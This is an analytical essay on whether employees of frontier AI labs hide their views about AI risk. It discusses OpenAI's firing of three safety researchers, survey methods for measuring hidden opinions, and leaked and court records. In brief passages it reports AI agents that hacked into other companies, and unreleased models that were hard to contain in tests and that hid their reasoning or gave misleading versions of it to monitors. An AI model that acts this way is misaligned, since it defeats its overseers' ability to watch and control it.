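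OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broken the trust essential to its work. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also shared a memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI had grounds to worry about secrecy. Model designs are among a lab's most valuable secrets, disappearing messages make it hard to check what someone has passed on, and the firings came weeks after the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging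 an executive meeting room.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied that they were the source of the September article and said it had undermined their own effort to get several companies to limit designs that people can't monitor. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's statement that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

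Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and she then clicked on a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI has not published details of any violation, and Forlini notes that the company did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Employers often have legal reasons not to discuss individual dismissals, and people who have just lost their jobs have reasons to describe events in their own favour. The reason may also differ from one researcher to the next. In their letter of October 29, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns.

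Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch runs a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers. His argument depends on accounts of events that OpenAI disputes, and a company can sincerely want evaluators to see its records while controlling which employees send which records.

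Colleagues who remain at OpenAI may not know the cause either, and their uncertainty is enough to change what they do. In an example with invented numbers, an employee with $2 million in future payouts thinks a call to an outside safety group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting her fired. The expected cost is $200, so she makes the call. After the dismissals, she thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth, but she sees a 20 percent chance that it was punishing contact with outside groups. If it was, she puts the risk of being fired at 1 in 20 per call. Her overall risk is now about 1 in 100 and the expected cost about $20,000, so she stops calling.

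When a company punishes an employee, it can limit the effect on other staff by explaining which conduct it punished. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, because otherwise everyone has to guess what is allowed. Wang told remaining employees that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with such groups "could be next".

The researchers reported, though, that the reasons OpenAI gave them concerned contact with outsiders and access to an email. None of them said it had cited an opinion about the AI race. The clearest lesson for colleagues is therefore to be careful about sharing what they know, which deprives outsiders of facts more than opinions. The fear could spread to opinions too, and the three believed this was already happening. In 2025 Nanda had thought labs were unlikely to fire people for speaking out because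 it would create martyrs, though he considered OpenAI more likely to make that mistake than a more bureaucratic company. The attention from Congress suggests he was right that firings could create martyrs, whatever OpenAI's motive was.

### Loyalty to a cause or an employer

People who believe in their company's mission may withhold criticism even when no one threatens them. Even after losing their jobs, Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had been much more than a job for them and that they would have preferred to stay out of the spotlight. One of their fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. An employee with the same fear might drop a justified complaint to protect a partnership she values more.

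Others are waiting for a better moment. The Anthropic employee who favoured a global moratorium did not campaign for one in 2025, but was keen to prepare for a push after a frightening incident or a rise in public support. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion, who had signed several open letters on AI regulation, suspected that a pause would do more good later, when AI systems could do alignment research during it. Kuran would count these reasons under intrinsic utility, not reputation. Waiting for such reasons isn't preference falsification unless the person also pretends to be content with the race. But colleagues can't tell someone who is waiting from someone who has no doubts, so waiting adds to pluralistic ignorance.

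### Taking cues from colleagues

In the same discussion, someone who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind described a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly and said it was stronger at OpenAI. Looking back, they often couldn't find anything concrete worth fearing. For a while they hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but they were still scared of making people angry enough to fire them.

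The former employee explained this as a kind of herding, in which very few people at a company judge for themselves whether a statement would do harm and almost everyone watches what the others treat as risky. If so, a team can overestimate the punishment for dissent as well as underestimate the number of dissenters. Insiders who keep quiet to preserve their influence then strengthen the taboo they are obeying. The former employee thought something similar had happened in Washington, where advocates had worked discreetly on AI risk until the release of ChatGPT suddenly made it acceptable to say more.

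Another commenter objected that ChatGPT had shown everyone what AI could do, so the episode was evidence that groups respond to visible facts, and only weak evidence that a few candid people can sway a group. The events of 2026 fit that objection fairly well, since NPR places the calls for a slowdown, including those from some lab executives, after OpenAI's agents had hacked into several companies. But those events don't rule out herding, because when everybody has heard about an incident, each employee can also infer that her colleagues are probably worried.

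The former employee suggested looking for something to say that a company could not punish without plainly acting unjustly. Being fired for saying it would then be a kind of win, because it would expose the company. This advice is easier to follow for someone who can afford to lose the job.

### Which views are costly, and where?

Several insiders, including the Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium, say they have suffered little for speaking candidly. An OpenAI employee who opposed any ban or pause still supported Leo Gao's right to speak his mind about the race, and thought it important that labs let employees do so. Even the three researchers whom OpenAI fired wrote that until that week staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They had some reason to idealise the culture they were defending, but their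 description doesn't fit a company where staff had long been afraid to raise concerns.

An employee risks little by warning of human extinction when her lab's leaders do the same. She risks more by drawing a conclusion they reject, such as that the lab should stop even if its rivals don't, or by reporting that a particular model is unsafe to release. Nanda said that researchers at Google DeepMind could say a fair amount in public about the dangers being real, but within limits. He considered critical comments much safer in company-wide chat channels than in an interview.

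Staff may also feel pressure to withhold the view that the danger is exaggerated. An OpenAI employee could publicly call the odds of catastrophe in the next few decades tiny. It is harder to know how expressing that opinion would affect someone at Anthropic, where a sceptic would be questioning a large part of the company's reason to exist.

Staff can speak freely inside a company without outsiders hearing what they think. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly complained about monitoring took their concern directly to executives. After the break-in, Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to the company about its security. He and his colleagues later noted that its August 31 reply had not mentioned the warnings.

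## What have anonymous surveys and interviews of staff found?

Surveys and interviews have reached thousands of AI researchers, but very few people known to work at a frontier lab. None of the studies compared the same group of staff's public and confidential answers to the same question, which would measure preference falsification directly. They do provide evidence of private doubts. Some lab researchers fear where automated AI research is heading, while some people in industry think the technology is oversold.

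### How can researchers measure a hidden view?

The simplest way to measure the gap between public and private views is to ask the same question under two conditions. In a made-up example, 600 employees of a lab agree to say whether their company should slow down even if its rivals don't. Researchers randomly assign 300 to answer under their own names, on a list their colleagues will see, and the other 300 to answer anonymously. If 20 percent of the named group and 32 percent of the anonymous group say yes, the gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Because the groups were assigned at random, the most likely explanation is that people answer differently when colleagues can see their answers.

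This design can still miss falsification in both directions. If 10 percent of staff hide their support for a slowdown and another 10 percent feign support to please worried colleagues, the two survey groups will show the same total support, although a fifth of staff are misreporting their views. Researchers could detect this by comparing each person's two answers, but they would need to know who gave them, so the second answer would no longer be anonymous.

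Staff also have to believe that their answers are anonymous, and on a small team a job title and starting year may be enough to identify someone. Two survey methods protect respondents even from the people running the survey.

In randomised response, each person privately flips a coin. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" whatever she thinks, and if it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If 40 percent of staff hold the sensitive view, about 70 percent will say "yes", made up of the 50 percent who got heads and the 20 percent who got tails and hold the view. Researchers estimate how many staff hold the view by subtracting 50 from the percentage who said "yes" and doubling the result. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but the protection is only partial, since a "yes" raises the chance that the person holds the view from 40 percent to 57. Some people who reject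 the view also won't say "yes" when the coin lands heads, which makes the estimate too low.

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking anyone to state it. One randomly chosen group of employees sees three harmless statements, such as "I have published a paper this year", "I have worked at another AI company" and "I cycle to work". A second group sees the same three plus "My company should slow down even if its rivals don't". Everyone reports how many of the statements are true for them, but not which ones. If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 2.0, the extra 0.4 must come from the added statement, so about 40 percent of staff agree with it. A count reveals the view of someone in the second group only if it is zero or four.

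The weakness of the method is its imprecision, because people's counts also vary with how many of them publish papers or ride bicycles. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 in both, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.9²/100 + 0.9²/100) ≈ 0.127

The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 25 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be from 15 to 65 percent, so the researchers could not tell whether the doubters were a small minority or a clear majority.

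The political scientist Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in Russia in early 2015, when well over 80 percent of Russians told pollsters they approved of Vladimir Putin. They estimated his support at about 80 percent, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly. Placebo tests suggested that the method slightly understated support, so the real gap may have been even smaller. They concluded that his popularity at the time was largely genuine. Nobody knows the true figure, so the study can't prove either measurement right, but it is a reason not to assume that agreement under pressure must be mostly fake.

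The next table shows the margins of error, in percentage points, for estimating how common a view is when 40 percent of people hold it. It uses the same assumptions as the examples above.

| People who answer | Direct anonymous question | Randomised response | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

These margins are a serious problem for workforces of a few thousand. If a lab has 3,000 employees and 300 take part in a list experiment, the margin is about 20 points. Cutting it to 10 would require roughly 1,250 people, or two in five employees. Even if all 3,000 took part, the margin would be about 6 points, because chance would decide which list each person saw. For a safety team of 50, the method is useless. Researchers studying one lab would probably learn more from a plain anonymous question, as long as staff trusted it, and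 could save list experiments for surveys that pool several labs.

None of these methods corrects for the people who ignore the survey. In a hypothetical lab of 2,000 people, 600, or 30 percent, privately want to slow down. If 15 percent of those 600 respond but only 5 percent of the other 1,400 do, the researchers get 90 answers from people who want to slow down and 70 from everyone else, and they report that 56 percent want to slow down. If the people who want to slow down are more nervous about responding and the two rates are reversed, the researchers report about 13 percent. Both results can occur even if every respondent tells the truth. In most studies of AI researchers that report a response rate, about a tenth or fewer of the people approached responded.

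### What do AI researchers in general think?

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024, the University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had recently put AI papers online. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Their response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started, but the analysed responses came from about 4 percent of the people emailed.

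Eighty-seven percent of these researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. The team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. About 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent misuse, 9 percent misinformation and 7 percent the effect on jobs. Only 3 percent named existential risk, a category for fears that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. Another 4 percent or so worried most about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control.

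The 3 percent covers only researchers who named extinction as their single greatest worry, so it doesn't measure how many take the risk seriously. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may still worry more about fraud, which she sees every day. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that when an earlier large survey asked for probabilities, roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues object to such questions because they treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. That objection is fair, but their own question also leaves out information, since it records only each researcher's greatest worry.

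For understanding the staff of AI companies, the comparison between sectors is more useful than the totals. Karanam, the team's main reader of the written answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure was about the same in academia and industry. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Company researchers were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7 percent, against 4 percent elsewhere) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9 percent, against 7 percent).

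If company researchers were hiding much more fear than academics, a confidential survey should have shown some of it, and this one points mildly the other way. However, "industry" here means any company whose staff publish AI papers, so it covers researchers at banks as well as those at OpenAI. Over three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and lab staff who do unpublished work on the most advanced models could have been on the mailing list only if they had also published something. The survey also took place two years before AI agents broke into other companies' systems and more than a thousand lab employees asked for help in pacing their own research.

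The finding about hype doesn't show that company researchers hide doubts about their own employers. Someone who worries most about hype may be thinking of competitors' claims, or may complain about it openly at work.

The London team suggested that public debate sounds more extreme than their results because the field's range of opinion is "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2025). If they are right, public debate can differ greatly from what most researchers think, without anyone misreporting a view, simply because company leaders and committed campaigners speak constantly while everyone else gets on with their work.

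Field asked more directly about speed in a smaller survey. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 answered. Among other things, he asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Overall, 23 percent wanted it as fast as possible, 28 percent soon but not as fast as possible, 42 percent eventually but not soon, and 7 percent never. In industry, 36 percent chose the fastest option, but none of the safety researchers did.

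The industry figure is based on very few people. Field counts 18 industry professionals, and his percentages for them are consistent with 14 answers, 5 of which were for the fastest option. With so few answers, the true share who favor that option in the group they came from could be anywhere from about 13 to 65 percent. His industry respondents also tended to agree both that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those opinions are compatible, and an interviewer who asked about only one would get a misleading impression.

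Field also found that those least worried about catastrophe tended to know least about the research on it. Sixty-three percent of his respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. An engineer may therefore sound relaxed about a danger because she has never studied the argument for it, and an observer could mistake this for hidden worry.

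Two surveys from 2026 show concern across the field. *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (University of Queensland, June 2026) describes a study of 272 experts from the AI industry, academia, government and the community, who saw AI as a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

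The second result can't show that most lab staff disagree with their employers. AI researchers are a much larger group than lab staff, and Field's survey suggests that opinions about speed vary with where people work. Some respondents may also favor slowing down only if all labs do so together. Researchers could test for this by asking respondents first whether all labs should slow down together, then whether their own lab should slow down alone.

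### What did lab researchers say in confidential interviews?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had done so previously, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. About one in seven of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. Interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers promised anonymity, let participants skip questions and offered to let them review their quotations before publication.

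The interviews were about whether AI systems will take over AI research and then improve themselves faster and faster, known as an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Lab researchers found explosive growth more plausible than academics did. Almost everyone favoured measures to make the companies more transparent, but they were split on whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a company crossed them.

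The figure of 20 out of 25 combines all the groups, so between two and seven of the seven current lab staff shared the concern, depending on how many of the five exceptions were lab staff. The recruitment also favoured people interested in the subject. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as self-improving AI, eight through relevant conference workshops and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, some of them made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who agree to an hour-long interview about intelligence explosions are also more likely than their colleagues to think the idea matters.

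Participants were also anonymous only in print. Each spoke to an interviewer who knew who they were and had come to the subject through AI safety. Anonymity in print protects a lab researcher from her employer, but she may still want to seem thoughtful and concerned to the interviewer. The Northwestern interviews with students had the same weakness. An interviewer from a lab's recruiting team might have heard more optimism from the same people.

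The confidential setting seems to have encouraged frankness. When asked whether labs would keep their most capable research systems to themselves, one current lab scientist predicted that the government would intervene and "the FBI would raid them". A company's press office would probably not approve that remark. Another scientist couldn't see what would happen after AI starts improving itself rapidly, and called that point an event horizon. Other current lab staff made much tamer predictions, such as that coding assistants would make them five times faster.

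Secrecy was among the participants' main concerns. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about future systems able to do AI research, 10 expected the labs to keep them for internal use, four expected the labs to release them, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or what the government did. Those who expected secrecy said that a lab would not want to hand such a system to its competitors, and that serving customers would take limited computing power away from the lab's own research. Those who expected release thought the labs would need the revenue. A startup founder said that many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while their companies have to raise another $20 billion every year.

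If the participants who expected secrecy are right, outsiders won't be able to test the most capable systems, which would make knowledge falsification by staff harder to detect.

These interviews do not show that lab researchers were saying something different in public. Field (2026) notes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that the companies often claim publicly to be on track to build AI that can design its own successor. OpenAI's chief scientist had described plans for automated researchers before the interviews took place. The project was therefore no secret. The interviews show that some of the people close to it found it alarming, but to show that they were hiding this, Field and colleagues would have had to ask each participant what they told their manager or said on conference panels. By the summer of 2026, lab employees were expressing much the same concern under their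 own names in *Pacing the Frontier*.

After a participant describes a risk, future interviewers could easily ask who else has heard them describe it that way, and what happened. The answers would still be self-reports, but they would distinguish a researcher who repeats her fears in every team meeting from one who is voicing them for the first time.

### Do staff report keeping quiet?

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October 2026 on a survey of AI workers by Movchan Agency, a commercial firm. Eighty-two percent said they had at some point stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. When the firm asked why, 42 percent mentioned a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent a fear of losing equity or vesting (earning the right to shares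 over time).

The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", although the headline described these as safety concerns. The 82 percent would include an engineer who thought a chart in a sales presentation looked too flattering and let it pass, as well as someone who had kept quiet once in a ten-year career. Most people in any profession have probably held back a criticism in a meeting at least once, so the figure for repeated silence is more informative, though it doesn't measure how serious the concerns were.

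"AI workers" could also cover anyone from a marketer at a chatbot startup to a safety researcher at Anthropic. Commercial firms often publish polls to attract press coverage, and dramatic percentages help with that. The poll is reasonable evidence that some people who work with AI hold back doubts for the reasons Kuran's theory would predict, including money, a motive for which there is little other direct testimony. But we can't infer much from it about how often this happens at frontier labs.

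Even so, the poll comes closer to measuring falsification than the larger academic surveys, because it covered the difference between what people thought and what they conveyed to colleagues. Seventy-two percent of respondents said they would support some form of pause on AI capabilities, and nearly one in four thought their own company overstated what its AI could do. Mousicos adds that many would leave for a company with a more honest public position.

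The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works for stronger protection for employees in the industry, runs a better-targeted survey. AIWI asks staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what concerns they know of, what stops people from speaking up, how their company evaluates concerns and where they could take them. It developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and intends to publish a report on the results.

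AIWI's main difficulty is confirming that anonymous respondents really work at a lab. Asking for company email addresses would make it fairly sure, but many people would then refuse to answer, while checking nothing would let a prankster or an activist fill in the form repeatedly. Instead, it recruits through channels that give some indication of who is responding, includes trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory answers and odd patterns in how people move through the form.

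These checks should stop casual impostors, but a former employee would probably pass the trivia questions. They are also in some tension with the promise of privacy. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection", but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean only that it collects nothing that could identify anyone. But the people it most wants to hear from include security-minded engineers who read such statements closely, and a small doubt might be enough to stop an employee with a large shareholding from taking the survey.

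Every question is optional, including the one about where the respondent works. That protects respondents, but if many skip that question, AIWI won't be able to tell whether fear is concentrated at one company, and it says it won't compare or rank companies anyway. AIWI's name may also attract staff who have had a complaint ignored and put off those who are content. And because the survey covers barriers to speaking up, its results could show how strong the pressure is without showing what people would say without it.

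### Would engineers stop if they were asked to?

One LessWrong commenter proposed an anonymous survey of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, who the commenter guessed numbered 40 to 80 at the time. They would rate from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to stop building language models for two years if their chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked them to. In this scenario, they would keep their salaries during the pause, and anyone who refused would be fired. They would then answer again, assuming that both Anthropic and OpenAI looked to be one to three years from artificial general intelligence.

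Unlike the surveys of the wider field, the proposal specifies one workforce, one concrete action and the alternative to it, so two people who gave the same rating would mean roughly the same thing. Answers to the second question would show whether staff become less willing to stop as the potential reward gets closer. The answers would also help outsiders judge Anthropic's public position that it would join a verified pause, since a company can't easily keep such a promise if its best engineers would leave for a rival rather than stop.

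However, the question is whether staff would follow their chief executive, not whether they think stopping would be right. Since staff would keep full pay if they complied and be dismissed if they refused, an engineer who considered the pause absurd might still give it a 10, the same answer as an engineer who had wanted a pause for years. To learn their private views, the researchers would have to remove the order and the threat of dismissal, and ask whether each engineer would want Amodei to announce such a pause.

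A workforce of 80 is also small enough for people to worry about being recognised. If 79 engineers answer 8 or higher and one answers 2, colleagues will try to guess who it was. Publishing only the average would help. Randomised response would too, but with 80 answers its margin of error would be about 20 points. The commenter also noted that the company was growing quickly, so the answers of its early staff might not hold for people hired later. Anthropic is now far larger, which makes anonymity easier to protect but also makes impressions from the early years a poor guide to what its staff think now.

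*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* outlines a scheme in which researchers, rather than their companies, would take on some personal risk and pledge to pause their work on AI if certain conditions were met. The proposal is based on the belief that many researchers are worried about the race but keep contributing to it for various reasons. The paper asks people with experience at the labs what version of a pledge they might accept.

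A signed pledge would be better evidence of commitment than a tick on a form, because the signatory could lose her job. For the same reason, it would undercount private support. Researchers could learn more by putting the text of the pledge into a survey, with a specific condition such as half of the researchers at every rival lab pausing too. They could randomly divide staff into three groups and ask the first whether they would sign publicly, the second whether they would want the pledge to succeed if nobody would ever know their answer, and the third to say anonymously whether they would sign. The third group is needed because part of any gap between the first two would reflect the personal sacrifice of pausing work. The difference between the first and third groups would come closest to measuring how much an audience changes what staff are prepared to say.

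## What have leaks, court records and unnamed sources shown?

Leaked messages and court exhibits show what insiders wrote, usually without expecting the public to read it. Outsiders can sometimes use them to compare what one person told different audiences, which they could not do with the surveys. But colleagues and bosses know who wrote an internal message, so its author may be falsifying her views there too.

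Two of the five best-documented cases mainly concern ordinary staff. OpenAI employees signed a petition in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman, and in 2026 unnamed sources described alarm inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The other three cases concern executives: private notes by Greg Brockman, a memo by Ilya Sutskever and a message to staff by Dario Amodei. Executives attract more lawsuits and leaks than engineers do, so outsiders have the best records of people who may be least typical of the workforce.

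### Can the newest models be safely released?

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, 2026, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who told her that the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

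The companies' leaders were already saying some of this in public. Two days earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) had presented OpenAI's internal perplexity measurements, which show how well its models predict text. Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures mattered more. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had quoted an essay by Amodei and posted that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, as the software developer Simon Willison noted at the time.

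Neither company disputed in its reply to Axios that staff were worried. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

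Staff differ more clearly from their employers over the companies' leaders and future training than over whether to release these models. An employee who thinks an unreleased model is too dangerous to release does not disagree with an employer that hasn't released it. Employees who knew what releasing the models would involve told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Criticizing executives in this way is riskier for staff than giving general warnings about AI.

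Confidentiality is the best innocent explanation for the sources' anonymity. A researcher may tell her manager that the company should stop training new models, but still need anonymity to tell a reporter how an unreleased model behaved. Mills didn't compare her sources' comments with what they say under their own names. Her report therefore shows that some insiders hold severe opinions they wouldn't put their names to in the press, but not that they praise their company's strategy elsewhere.

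It also can't show how common those opinions are. Suppose two companies employ 4,000 people each. At the first, 200 employees think the newest model can never be safely released, and 12 percent of them are willing to talk to a reporter. At the second, 2,400 think so, but only 1 percent of them will talk. The reporter finds 24 sources at each company, although the doubters make up 5 percent of the first workforce and 60 percent of the second.

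Mills' sources described their colleagues' views as well as their own, so two dozen of them are more informative than two dozen survey answers. How much more depends on whom they talk to at work, since a member of a safety team may hear mostly from other worried people. Some of the sources also worked outside the two companies. The headline's phrase "too powerful to ever release" is also stronger than the article's claims. An engineer who thinks current safeguards are inadequate but expects better ones next year would fit the article but not the headline.

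### What did Greg Brockman write in 2017?

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, founded the lab in 2015 with Altman, Sutskever and Elon Musk, who gave it about $38 million. Musk sued in 2024, accusing the others of breaking their promise to run it as a nonprofit, and his lawyers obtained personal files in which Brockman had recorded his thoughts. Brockman apparently wrote these notes for himself, so they are closer to a private view than anything else in the public record about the labs.

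In her January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers compared the notes with what the founders were telling Musk. On September 20, 2017, after months of argument about how to raise more money, Musk told them to leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Musk through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk, that he would like to continue with it too.

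In his own files that month, Brockman called the dispute "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On November 6 he wrote that he and Sutskever had concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a public purpose. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". In January 2018 he was still assuring Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

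OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) offers the best innocent explanation and prints longer extracts. Right after the line about a lie, Brockman worked out that they should instead tell Musk they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. Read in full, the passage looks like an attempt to avoid making a false promise. OpenAI says that Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to show their commitment by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for some time, and that they never accepted.

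The founders also seem to have been undecided. In the same notes, Sutskever says his preferences are "not set in stone" and he could be happy with a nonprofit. Brockman ranked a suitably controlled b-corp first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to do their own thing third. Zilis told Musk in February 2018 that OpenAI's leaders still weren't sure whether to stay a nonprofit, according to messages quoted by PC Gamer. So Brockman could have been sincere when he said he would like to continue with the nonprofit, even though it was his second choice.

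That explanation accounts less well for the founders' view of Musk himself. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote on November 6. OpenAI acknowledges that its leaders privately considered removing Musk from the board that month, but says they decided against it because they thought they had a moral duty to keep trying to work with him. So even by the company's own account, they were hiding something important from Musk while he was asking for their commitment.

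They had practical reasons to hide it. Musk had been donating $5 million a quarter, and they feared that he would start a competing project at Tesla. Their secrecy was closer to a negotiating tactic than to the conformity that Kuran described. The episode is better evidence of how founders handle a powerful donor than of what engineers tell one another in private.

No court decided whether the founders had deceived Musk. Gonzalez Rogers wrote only that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, and at that stage the law required her to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk. Brockman testified that he had never made a commitment to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, Yuan (2026) reported in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*. *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that no "smoking-gun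 document" had emerged after two weeks of testimony. The jury rejected Musk's claims on May 18 because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The lawsuit also revealed that in March 2018, after Altman shared plans for a new commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, asked colleagues whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Sixteen months later, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Scott may have received a satisfactory answer by then, and he was asking about the donors' wishes, not whether the investment would be good for Microsoft.

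### Why did Ilya Sutskever sign?

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member when the board fired Altman in November 2023. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes his testimony in the Musk trial about the evidence he had collected of Altman's dishonesty. In a 52-page document, he told the board that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another.

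Within days of the firing, he apologised on social media for his part in it and signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. He kept quiet about the memo's accusations, so someone who saw only the apology and the signature could have concluded that he now trusted Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that he said in court in May 2026 that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

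This is also the best innocent explanation. By that weekend, OpenAI no longer looked likely to stay intact under a different chief executive. Someone who thought Altman was dishonest could sincerely want him back if the alternative was the company's collapse, just as a lab employee who dislikes the AI race can want her lab to stay in it. When Sutskever expressed regret for his "participation in the board's actions", he could have meant that firing Altman had been a mistake, without withdrawing the accusations.

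But staff had also increasingly pressed him over the weekend to change sides, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). He gave his explanation two and a half years later, when saving the company was a more flattering reason than giving in to colleagues. Both reasons may have mattered, and probably no document could show what he would have done without that pressure.

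Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who briefly ran the company after Altman's removal, also had doubts about him. In recorded testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said she had been concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". At least two of the people who worked most closely with Altman had therefore distrusted him, while the workforce looked almost unanimous to outsiders in wanting him back.

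### What can the staff petition prove?

In the letter that Sutskever signed, employees threatened to leave, and said they might follow Altman to Microsoft, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures from a staff of roughly 770. Fortune (2023) soon reported that nearly all of the more than 700 employees had signed. The trade site Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI employees threaten mass resignation over Altman’s dismissal* gives a figure of about 730 of 770 employees, or 95 percent.

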